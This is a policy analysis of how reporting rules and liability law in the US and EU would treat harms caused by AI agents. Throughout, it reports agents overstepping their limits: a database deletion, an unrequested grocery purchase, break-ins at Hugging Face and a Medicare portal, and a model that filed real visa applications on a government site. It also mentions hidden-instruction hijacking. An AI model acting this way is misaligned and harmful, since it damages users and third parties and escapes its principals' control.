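New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The final law's reporting trigger is therefore probably narrower than the bill's. The law covers large frontier developers, using the same $500 million revenue threshold that California uses for its largest companies. They must report within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026),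 so it did not apply to any event in 2026.

Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) calls it the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the Illinois and New York laws as frameworks inspired by SB 53. If the Illinois trigger and deadline also follow California's, the test events would be no more reportable there than in California. An auditor could still help by finding an incident that a developer had missed or wrongly judged too minor to report. Mission Local notes that SB 53 does not require third-party auditors, and that METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, could investigate the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI let them. OpenAI limited their inquiry to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine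 how well the company had responded.

### The EU's serious incident

The EU's AI Act has no billion-dollar threshold. Article 3(49) defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
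- "serious harm to property or the environment".

The word "malfunction" fits an agent's bad decision better than anything in the cybersecurity definitions, and "indirectly" broadens the definition further. The European Commission's draft guidance from September 2025 includes the example of an AI system that misreads a medical image and leads a doctor to choose a harmful treatment. By the same reasoning, an agent's bad advice could lead to a serious incident even if a person carried it out, as reportedly happened at Meta.

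For deletions, the main uncertainty is whether data counts as "property". SB 53 expressly includes intangible property, so a database could count if the loss were large enough. The AI Act does not define the word, and some national laws, including Germany's civil code, ordinarily treat only physical objects as things that one can own. If the data were about people, a company that had lost it might also rely on the part of the Act's definition that covers fundamental rights, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. A weekend without car bookings would be a strained example of such a breach.

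The duty to report is much narrower than the definition of a serious incident. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own names. High-risk systems include safety components of certain products and AI used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and critical infrastructure. A provider must report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if critical infrastructure is disrupted. An organisation that uses the system must tell the provider first and then the authority.

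Coding and shopping agents are not on the high-risk list. Either could fall within it if an employer used it to sort job applications, and the employer might then legally become the provider, with the provider's duty to report. An agent that deleted applications while sorting them would be much closer to requiring a report under Article 73 than one that deleted car bookings, even if both made the same mistake with the same kind of token.

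According to Pustozerova and colleagues, Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products under existing EU safety rules. The rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in the same chapter of the Act as those requirements, so Article 73 probably doesn't bind anyone in practice before then.

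Even after 2027, an AI authority may not learn of every serious incident with a high-risk system. For the listed high-risk uses, Article 73 requires a provider that already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law to report only breaches of fundamental rights. For example, if a bank's credit-scoring system caused serious financial harm, the report might go only to the financial supervisor.

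The AI Act could still help investigators who start late, because it will require high-risk systems to keep logs and companies to retain them for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the Act doesn't specify what a log must record about an agent's use of tools, and that six months may be too short for harm that builds up slowly. OpenAI's search for past break-ins covered more than six months of records.

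### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

A different part of the AI Act already applies to developers of the most powerful models. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The duty applies even if nobody uses the model for a high-risk purpose. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

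Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet the duty. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show that it complies in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta refused. Pustozerova and colleagues call the commitment the most operationally detailed EU instrument on incident reporting. It sets these deadlines for a first report, counted from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

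| Type of incident | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The cybersecurity row goes beyond the four results in Article 3(49) and doesn't require an injury. Of the AI safety rules in force, it comes closest to covering a break-in by a developer's own agents. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so a report under the Code would have been due by 25 July. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not name them.

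A developer could dispute whether the Code applies, because the AI Act's duties concern models that a company places on the EU market. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's early account of the break-in named GPT-5.6 Sol, a released product, and an internal prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release. It is less clear that Article 55 would cover an incident involving only an unreleased prototype, and the agent at the Medicare portal was internal to OpenAI. The breach must also be serious, and Services Australia's staff had rated the effect of the access as low.

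### How each rule treats the test events

The table assumes that each rule was in force and that the company was within its territory. The New York column uses the 2025 bill to show what a risk-based trigger would add. I included the Hugging Face incident alongside the three test events because most of the proposals were made in response to it.

| Event | SB 53 | OpenAI's proposed definition | New York's 2025 bill | AI Act, Article 73 | Code of Practice |
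|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS deletion | No | No | Unlikely | No, not a high-risk use | Only if the lost data are property and the harm is serious |
| Unwanted eggs | No | No | No | No | No |
| Medicare access | No | Probably | Possibly | No, not a high-risk use | Possibly, if the model is covered |
| Hugging Face break-in | Officially no; the fourth limb is arguable | Yes | Probably | No, not a high-risk use | Probably |

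### Why an obvious malfunction can still go unreported

SB 53's reporting duty depends on both the size of the model and the severity of the incident, and it applies only to companies that train a model above the computing threshold. In the PocketOS deletion, Anthropic, which built the model, is the only party that clearly could have had to report, but it had no direct part in the event and learned of it from outside. Cursor and Railway were closely involved, but Railway is a cloud host and does not train such models. PocketOS only used the agent. If the agent had been built on a smaller model, nobody would have had a duty to report, because SB 53 only encourages reports about models below the threshold.

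The severity test would then exclude almost any loss to a business. A deletion that cost a company $10 million would ruin many firms, but it is 1% of the SB 53 threshold. A hundred such deletions by agents on the same model would still not meet the threshold if each was a separate incident. The EU's NIS2 rules, by contrast, can add repeated failures together.

Even a very large loss might not be a critical safety incident under SB 53. For example, an agent told to remove a bank's old test accounts might delete the live ones instead, and customers might lose more than $1 billion. SB 53 counts this as a catastrophic risk only if the model also did one of the three listed things. The agent did not help with a weapon. A mistaken deletion is hard to call a cyberattack, and it isn't theft, because the agent took nothing. Lawyers would argue about whether an agent evaded its user's control if it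 misunderstood its job and would have stopped when told to.

The third limb raises the same difficulty in cases of injury. If an agent deletes a hospital's medication records and a patient is injured by being given the wrong drug, the developer must report only if there was a "loss of control" of the model, which SB 53 does not define. A company could say that the agent was under control and made a mistake. SB 53 does not require an attacker, but its wording fits a model that acts like an attacker better than one that makes a mistake.

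### Should the thresholds be lower?

There are good reasons for a high threshold. The legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Cal OES is an emergency office and can do little for a firm that has lost its bookings. If it received reports of every deleted folder, its staff might take longer to notice a report about a bioweapon.

Ziosi and co-authors, one of whom now works at Anthropic and another at Cal OES, defend SB 53's general approach on other grounds. They argue that governments that regulate too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to harm. SB 53 addresses this by producing evidence first, with companies disclosing what they know and the state checking it. A broad duty to report could also discourage companies from looking for incidents, because SB 53's reporting deadline runs from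 when a developer discovers one. A company that searched a year of old records, as OpenAI did, would face a new deadline for every incident it found.

The last objection has some force, but a legislature could address it by giving companies more time to report incidents they find in old records. The argument from evidence counts against the present threshold, because a law meant to gather evidence gathers very little if almost nothing qualifies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. When so few events meet the threshold, an outsider can't tell a company that has nothing to report from one that is ignoring its duty. Cal OES's first yearly summary could be nearly empty for either reason. Ziosi and co-authors themselves want California to ensure that the government receives enough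 information about serious incidents.

Under a severity threshold, whether an incident must be reported also depends partly on luck. An agent that picks the wrong volume has made the same error whether the volume holds car bookings or medication records. Smaller incidents are much more common, so a regulator could learn from them which permissions and missing confirmations lead to harm before somebody is hurt. This argument is strongest for agents already in wide use. It is weaker for the dangers SB 53 was mainly written for, such as help with a biological weapon, because reports of deleted databases would teach the state almost nothing about them.

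## Do payment rules and product liability law cover what is left?

Payment rules and product liability law cover some of what is left, but less in the United States than in Europe. The unwanted eggs fall outside nearly every security and AI safety rule because the purchase damaged no data or system. Under payment law, a US bank could probably refuse a refund because the buyer had let the agent use his account. From 9 December 2026, a new EU law on defective products gives consumers a claim against software makers for deleted data, but businesses such as PocketOS cannot use it. None of these rules requires anyone to tell a public body that an agent caused the loss.

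### Unauthorised payments in US law

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, protects American consumers when money leaves their bank accounts electronically, for example by debit card. The bank must bear most of the loss from an unauthorised transfer, often all but $50 if the customer reports a stolen card quickly. According to the text on the legal website Lexaris, a transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiated it "without actual authority" and the consumer received no benefit.

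The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave an "access device", until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. An access device is a card, a PIN or another way to start a transfer. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, gives the example of a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed. The consumer is fully liable in that case. If Geoffrey Fowler, the columnist in the egg incident, had lent his debit card to a nephew for one errand and the nephew had also bought eggs, the bank would not have had to reimburse him for them.

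Credit cards come under a different law, the Truth in Lending Act, which caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a cardholder lent his card to a business associate and allowed him to spend $500. The associate charged about $5,300, and an Alabama appeals court held that this was not unauthorised use.

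Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so Operator, the agent that bought the eggs, cannot be the "person other than the consumer" who initiated the transfer. A bank could conclude that Operator was Fowler's tool, like his web browser, and that he had therefore made the payment himself, which would end his claim. That would be an odd description, because Fowler had asked only for a price comparison, but the regulation has no separate category for a consumer's own malfunctioning tool.

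Fowler's best argument is that the person was OpenAI, which ran Operator on its own servers and had no authority to buy anything. The bank would reply that he had given OpenAI access. He could answer that he gave his card details to Instacart, the grocery service, and gave Operator access only to his Instacart account. The commentary gives little help on whether a shop login with a saved card is an access device, since its examples are cards, PINs and telephone codes. Even if Fowler won that point, the bank could argue that he benefited from the payment if the eggs arrived.

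After one bad experience with an agent, a consumer can tell the bank that the agent no longer has authority. Any later transfer by the agent would then be much more likely to count as unauthorised.

### The banks rewrite their terms

Several large banks have tried to settle the question by contract. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) reports that in one week in October, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said they would not let outside agents log in with customers' passwords. The immediate trigger was apparently Muse, a personal agent that Meta had launched a few weeks earlier. The article lists several risks, including an agent exceeding a spending limit or acting beyond its customer's consent, which can happen without a fraudster.

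Wells Fargo lets customers use AI agents at their own risk. Its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers that the bank may treat requests from a third-party AI tool as if they came directly from them. According to National Law Review, the new terms treat every transaction that an agent initiates as authorised by the customer. Chase's new agreement similarly treats customers who give an agent access as authorising everything it does. National Law Review gives its effective date as 1 January 2027, but More, in *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, says it took effect on 27 October. Chase's *Terms of use* for its website also make users responsible if an agent misreads their instructions, does something unintended or exceeds its authority. PNC and Citizens have followed with similar terms, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack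 down on AI agent use by customers*.

Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, told investors that "there's a liability transfer" when customers use outside agents, but a bank probably can't shift liability just by changing its terms. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act voids any agreement in which a consumer waives the rights it grants, and Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) also notes that the banks' warnings don't automatically override federal law. Calling a transfer authorised in the terms should therefore make no difference if it is unauthorised under Regulation E, or if the customer had no protection to begin with. The terms may still have a large practical effect, because customers who read that they are liable are less likely to ask for their money back.

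According to More, Citi's terms say that the bank need not investigate whether an agent acted against the customer's instructions, "subject to applicable law". Regulation E requires a bank to investigate when a customer reports an unauthorised transfer, normally within ten business days. But if the bank treats every transfer by an agent as authorised, nobody has to ask whether the customer or the agent chose the payment.

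National Law Review reports that regulators privately welcomed the restrictions but indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect the disputes to reach the courts. The press has already reported incidents that could lead to such disputes. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* relays an Axios report that some agents with customers' passwords appeared to act beyond their instructions, although Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

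Under the CFPB's commentary, a consumer has no liability for an erroneous transfer that a bank employee initiates. A court might apply the same reasoning to a mistake by the bank's own AI assistant. TechRadar notes that Citi's new terms concern only third-party agents.

### Undoing the purchase

Fowler could also try to cancel the order itself. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 of the act allows two programs to make a contract without a human reviewing it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that a shopping agent can probably bind its user.

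Section 10 lets people undo some mistakes. Under Arizona's version, Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, an individual can avoid the effect of an error he made "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person" if that program gave him no chance to prevent or correct it. He must promptly tell the other side, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The typical case is a shopper who types 110 instead of 10 into an online order form. The official comment, which appears in Colorado Revised Statutes' *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 24-71.3-110*, suggests that sellers protect themselves with a confirmation screen.

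The egg purchase doesn't fit this wording well. Operator made the error, not Fowler, and Operator was not the shop's program. If the shop's checkout page displayed the order before accepting it, the shop also offered the opportunity that section 10 requires.

Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) reads section 10 more generously, as letting customers reverse a transaction when the purchasing agent gave them no means to prevent or correct the error. It advises companies that offer such agents to add a review step. On this reading, Fowler was an individual dealing with OpenAI's program, and the missing safeguard was the confirmation request that Operator never sent. But his instructions to Operator were clear, so he made no error in dealing with it. The shop would also lose a sale because of a fault in someone else's software. A court that wanted to help Fowler would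 find it easier to hold OpenAI to its advertised promise that Operator would ask before buying.

### The European test of consent

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment, normally by the end of the next business day. Under these rules, a customer in Fowler's position would argue that he had consented to a search, not a payment.

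The bank would point to the agreed form of consent, usually a password, a fingerprint or a code. If the agent could complete that step, the bank's records would show consent. Under PSD2, however, a record that somebody used the card does not necessarily prove that the payer authorised the payment. The bank can still refuse a refund if the payer was grossly negligent with his credentials. It is unsettled whether giving them to a well-known company's agent is gross negligence, but the banks' recent warnings make it harder for customers to say they didn't know the risk.

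PSD2 might also have stopped the purchase. For most online payments, a European bank must check the payer's identity in two ways and tie the approval to a particular shop and amount. A buyer would typically have to approve the price on their phone. Banks may skip the check for payments of up to €30, and the eggs cost $31.43, which was almost exactly that amount in February 2025. If a bank skips the check and the payment turns out to be unauthorised, the payer bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently.

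The agent's legal status matters in each of these rules, though not in the same way.

| How the law might see Operator | Regulation E | UETA section 10 | PSD2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted helper, like the nephew | No refund until Fowler tells the bank to stop its payments | Doubtful, because the error was the helper's | Depends partly on national rules about acting for someone else |
| A tool that OpenAI operates | Perhaps unauthorised, if Fowler gave OpenAI no access device | Only on the generous reading | Good case for a refund |
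| Fowler himself, or his own tool | No refund, because he made the payment | Covers his error only if the shop gave him no chance to correct it | Bank will argue that he consented |

European consumers have a simpler remedy for many unwanted purchases. They can usually withdraw from an online order within 14 days without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter whether they or an agent placed it. The right doesn't cover food that spoils quickly, which might include eggs.

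None of this would have helped the creator of Lobstar Wilde, the agent that sent a stranger tokens worth about $441,000 on paper. No bank was involved, and cryptocurrency transfers generally can't be reversed unless the recipient sends the tokens back.

### Card disputes and signed permissions

A buyer can also ask his bank for a chargeback, in which the bank takes the money back from the shop under the card network's rules. Visa sorts disputes into fraud, authorisation problems, processing errors and consumer disputes, such as goods that never arrived. An order that an agent placed without permission, and that the shop delivered correctly, does not fit naturally into any of these categories. Fowler's bank could file it as fraud, and the shop could answer that the order came from his account and went to his address. If the bank won anyway, the egg order would appear in the statistics as fraud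 even though nobody had committed a crime.

Visa and Mastercard both announced programmes in 2025 that give agents their own restricted payment credentials, but it is unclear whether either network has since written dispute rules for purchases that go against the user's instructions. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America is limiting agents until it has worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorises.

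Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, is designed to produce better evidence. A buyer who is present signs the final basket electronically, while one who will be absent signs an instruction beforehand, with conditions such as a maximum price. If Operator had used such a scheme, nobody could have produced a signature from Fowler, and the dispute would have been short. The scheme is less useful when an agent chooses badly within the buyer's limits. If the buyer had signed an instruction to buy eggs for less than $40, a dozen for $31.43 would have complied with it, even though the price was unreasonable.

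Other companies have set their own rules for agents. Target's customer agreement classifies agents' purchases as authorised by the customer, according to Black Enterprise. Amazon keeps unauthorised agents off its site. Meta accepts some of the risk, and Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts* describes free cover on Muse's purchases of up to $1,000 per claim for damage, loss, price drops and "other issues". It is unclear from this description whether the cover includes purchases the user never wanted.

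### Lost photographs and lost bookings

Banks and card networks have procedures for payments such as the egg purchase. Deleted data has had no comparable remedy, but the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) creates one for consumers. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness, though the injured person must still show a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

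Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is narrower and leaves out most purely online services. Companies that develop AI systems count as manufacturers, and so does a company that sells somebody else's agent under its own brand, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. If a faulty component caused the defect, the victim can also sue the component's maker, which might be the company that built the model. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

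The right to compensation covers only death or injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data "not used for professional purposes". Suppose a teacher in Lyon asks an agent to free up space on her laptop and it deletes 15 years of family photographs. The table compares her position with that of a French company in PocketOS's situation.

| Requirement | The teacher's photographs | The company's booking database |
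|---|---|---|
| The claimant is a human being | Yes | No |
| The data had no professional use | Yes | No |
| The agent reached the market after 9 December 2026 | Depends on the version | No, if the deletion happened in April 2026 |
| There is a loss to compensate | Only if she can't get the pictures back for free | Yes, including the cost of the weekend's disruption, but the directive doesn't cover it |

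The company fails the first two requirements, so waiting for a newer version of the agent would not help. The directive excludes data that has any professional use, but it excludes property only when its use is exclusively professional. If the teacher sells a few of the photographs, she may lose her claim for those files, though her laptop would still count if the agent somehow destroyed it. The legislators said they made the rule for data stricter to avoid too many lawsuits.

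The teacher would also have no claim if she could recover the data for free, because she would have no material loss. She might have a backup, be able to download another copy, or have the company restore the data for her. If a recovery firm charges her €900, she can claim that amount. If the pictures are gone for good, their value is mostly sentimental, and whether she can be compensated for that depends on national law.

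### Proving that the agent was defective

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. According to the preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm. This largely rules out the defence that everyone knows agents make mistakes and that the company's terms say so.

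The rules on evidence help the teacher too. Once her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant records, and if it refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. The preamble's example is an exploding glass bottle, and an agent that deletes the family album while clearing temporary files seems similar. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she has to show only that a defect is likely, without explaining how the model works. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

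The company may have a stronger defence in the teacher's own conduct. A court can reduce or refuse compensation if her fault contributed to the loss, for instance if she had switched off the agent's confirmation requests. The company could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge at the time. That would be hard to maintain after the well-publicised deletions of 2025 and 2026, and some member states exclude this defence for some products.

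Whether an attacker was involved makes little difference to the teacher's claim. If the agent was defective and obeyed a hidden instruction on a web page, the attacker's part does not reduce the company's liability to her. She can therefore claim before anyone has worked out which of the possible explanations is right, whereas several of the reporting rules depend on the explanation.

### Which agents and which losses the directive misses

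The new rules apply only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive, which has no provision for lost data, still governs older ones. According to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the two regimes are expected to run side by side for about ten years. It also reports that national preparations were uneven in late October, with Germany well advanced and Spain at an early stage.

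Frequent software updates make it harder to say when an agent was put on the market. According to the preamble, an update that substantially modifies a product puts it on the market again. A minor update would not qualify, but replacing the model inside an agent might if it increased the risk and changed the agent's purpose or performance in a way the maker had not foreseen.

The directive does not cover lost money on its own, so it does not cover the money spent on the eggs. In its comparison with the banks, ActuIA likewise says that the seller of an agent is liable for injuries and destroyed personal files, while the customer bears the lost money. The people who arrived at rental counters during the PocketOS outage would have no claim either, because inconvenience and the cost of a replacement taxi are not among the three kinds of damage the directive covers.

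EU product liability law does not cover the Medicare access because Services Australia is not a human being and a leak is not destruction of data. OpenAI's agent was also internal, and a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service in the EU.

Another proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based lawsuits easier and helped companies as well as consumers. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, and notes that recent incidents have intensified the debate about harm during testing. In late October, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back.

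Italy's Decree 160/2026 has already been in force since 30 September. It lets anyone harmed by an AI system seek evidence from the other side, rely on a rebuttable presumption of causation and sue the liability insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. If "anyone" includes companies, a company like PocketOS would be better placed in Italy than in France. The UK is still consulting. Its Law Commission proposed on 8 October to treat software and AI systems as products, and the final report is expected in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

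### Why American victims usually end up with the contract

US product liability is mostly state law, and two obstacles stand in the way of a claim for deleted data.

Under the economic-loss rule, a buyer whose defective product causes only financial loss, or damages only itself, generally can't sue the manufacturer for negligence or a defect and must rely on the contract. The Supreme Court adopted the rule for maritime cases in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), where faulty turbines had damaged only themselves. If the turbines had set fire to other property, the manufacturer could have been liable. An AI agent's deletion of records is harder to classify, because the agent destroys something other than itself but the loss is mainly financial. Courts haven't settled whether data is "other property" under the rule.

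The other obstacle is the word "product", which traditionally meant a physical object. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed product liability claims against the maker of Character.AI, a chatbot app, after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed her reasoning. Because the case concerned a death, the economic-loss rule did not apply, and the ruling would help someone injured by an agent more than someone who lost a database.

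In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. It would remove the doubt about whether AI software counts as a product, but Congress has not passed it.

That leaves the contract, which the software company wrote. Standard terms for online software typically exclude lost profits and lost data, and cap remaining liability at a few months' or a year's fees. Suppose a small company pays $40 a month for each of five programmers to use a coding agent, with a cap of one year's fees. If the agent deletes the company's database and the disruption costs $60,000, the company can recover at most $2,400, or 4% of its loss. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such caps, for example after gross negligence, but they are reluctant to set aside terms that two businesses agreed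 to.

The cap would hardly matter for Fowler. OpenAI's consumer terms have limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the previous year's fees, and the eggs cost $31.43. His difficulty would be that the loss is too small to justify a lawsuit.

The new directive overrides any contract term that limits a manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so European consumers can't sign away their rights under it. For businesses, the position in Europe is closer to the American one, and a company's main remedy is usually whatever its supplier agreed to.

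### Who learns about the loss

Even when a claim succeeds, very few people learn that an agent caused the harm. In a payment dispute, the buyer, the two banks, the shop and the card network may each hold part of the file. An agent that uses the customer's password appears in the bank's records as the customer, so the bank can't count the case as one involving an agent unless the customer mentions it.

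European banks send regulators statistics on payment fraud, which cover unauthorised payments and payments that a fraudster tricked the payer into making. If a bank decides that a customer authorised his AI agent's purchase, the purchase counts in neither group. In the US, the CFPB publishes a database of consumer complaints. A researcher could search the customers' descriptions for mentions of AI agents, but few people would complain to a federal agency about a purchase as small as a dozen eggs.

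Lawsuits are not much better as a record of incidents, because companies settle many claims confidentially and many American consumer contracts send disputes to private arbitration. The EU directive requires member states to publish final judgments from their appeal courts and the Commission to collect them in a database, but the teacher's €900 claim is unlikely to reach an appeal court. The first judgments about agents will probably take years to appear, and they will concern unusually expensive or contested cases.

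If Meta's cover for Muse includes unwanted purchases, Meta may have the best data, because users would have a reason to report every such purchase, however small. But Meta has no general duty to publish the claims.

The banks' restrictions could eventually produce more useful data. National Law Review suggests that when a customer withdraws an agent's permission, bank staff should record the agent's name and provider. A large bank that did this would soon have a list of the agents its customers had stopped trusting. Chase's website terms require agents to label their traffic clearly, and Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy to signal when an agent is acting for a customer. Labels would let a bank or shop separate agents' orders from people's and compare how often customers dispute each.

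At present, though, Chase will probably block an agent that identifies itself and tries to move money. An agent that logs in with its user's password and doesn't identify itself may get through, so the rule that would make agents countable also gives their makers a reason not to identify them.

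## Would a single reporting category close the gap?

A single category would help only if companies could use it before they knew what had caused an incident. Many first reports are due within 24 or 72 hours, when a company usually knows what it has lost but may not know whether somebody hijacked its agent. A single intake process, where the company describes the damage first and adds the cause later, would work better than a new category. Lawmakers could also widen the security definitions to cover any cause, create a separate category for AI incidents, or leave the matter to contracts, courts and insurers.

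### What a company knows when the report is due

Crane, the founder of PocketOS, knew within minutes that an agent had deleted his database, but he could not have known so soon that nobody had hijacked it. To rule that out, someone would have had to search everything the agent had read that afternoon, including the file that held the token, for a hidden instruction. Under the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, whether the event could be a control incident depends on whether the agent was hijacked, although Railway would have received the same request either way.

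Suppose 100 firms lose data through their agents in a year (the numbers are invented). After 72 hours, 45 firms know that the agent acted on its own, 15 know that somebody hijacked it, and 40 can't tell. Of those 40, 30 will eventually find that the agent acted on its own. If firms must report only the cases where the agent acted on its own, and the 40 uncertain firms stay silent, the authority learns of 45 of the 75 such cases. If all 40 report, ten of the 85 reports fall outside the category. If firms must report only the loss at first and can add the cause later, all 100 can report on time. Even if ten of the uncertain firms never send an update, the authority learns of all 100 losses and the causes of 90.

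Lawmakers could instead count the deadline from when the company learns the cause, but a company that never investigated would then never have to report. Deadlines are also getting shorter. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that from the start of 2027, the New York and Illinois laws will allow 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, under essentially the same definition of an incident. A developer may therefore have three days to decide whether an injury came from a loss of control or an ordinary mistake.

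### Widening the security definitions

The best argument for counting harm from any cause as a security incident is that the reporting channels already exist. US bank regulators have accepted reports of failed upgrades and staff errors since their 2021 rule took effect. Under this broader definition, nobody would have to ask whether an agent had "lawful authority" to delete a table.

The strongest objection is that a single category could overwhelm the agencies that read the reports. Heather Hogsett of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, told lawmakers that CISA was already "deluged with information that's not helpful to them", according to GovCIO Media's *Cyber Incident Reporting Key to Robust Federal Security Strategies*. Critics of CISA's proposed rule for critical infrastructure also fear a flood of unhelpful reports. A definition that covered any cause would bring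 in failed disks and botched updates, and only some of the reported incidents would involve agents. An attacker who has just broken into one company may be moving on to the next, and staff busy with software errors could fail to warn that company in time.

That is a good argument for a high severity threshold but a weak one for a test of cause. An agency that pursues attackers needs to hear from companies that aren't sure, because a hijacked agent and a mistaken one can leave the same line in a log. If a company may stay silent whenever it blames its own agent, it will sometimes be wrong, and the attacker will gain time. The agency can sort its reports by asking whether the company suspects an attack, as the EU's NIS2 rules already do. Reports also have other uses. The Australian Signals Directorate uses them to assist organisations, identify trends and improve its advice, according to its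 *Information security manual* (2026). A report of a deletion by an agent would be useful for all three.

Wider definitions would still miss small firms like PocketOS, unwanted purchases, and developers like OpenAI whose agents harm only other people's systems.

### A separate category for AI incidents

Some harmful actions by agents have little to do with security, and a separate category would let officials study them together. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model asked to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department said its systems had never been compromised, so there would have been little to put in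 a security report. Hoefer argues that officials can dismiss one strange event, but that a collection of them starts to reveal patterns.

The visa applications would probably count as a control incident under the October guidance. Its examples also include unauthorised financial transactions, so an agent's purchase could qualify if it were significant, but buying a dozen eggs is too minor.

The strongest objection to a category like this one is that it depends on the cause. Parnes also complains that it leaves out harm from prompt injection. Lawmakers could avoid both problems with a broader definition, such as the one in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which covers events that resulted in real-world harm or could have. A company would then need to know only that an AI system was involved. Even that may take time to establish if the agent uses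 an employee's password.

A reporting category also doesn't guarantee good reports. The EU has one of the few AI-specific channels already in force, and OpenAI used it to report the Hugging Face break-in. Fischer and Presta write that the EU's AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They add that it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in, because the Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but isn't binding.

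### One intake, with the cause filled in later

The US Federal Communications Commission already collects telephone outage reports in this way, using the same form whether the cause is a cut cable, a software error or sabotage. A phone company generally has to notify the commission within two hours of discovering an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and could affect 900,000 user-minutes, for example 30,000 customers for half an hour. It sends a fuller report within three days and a final one, with the root cause, within 30 days.

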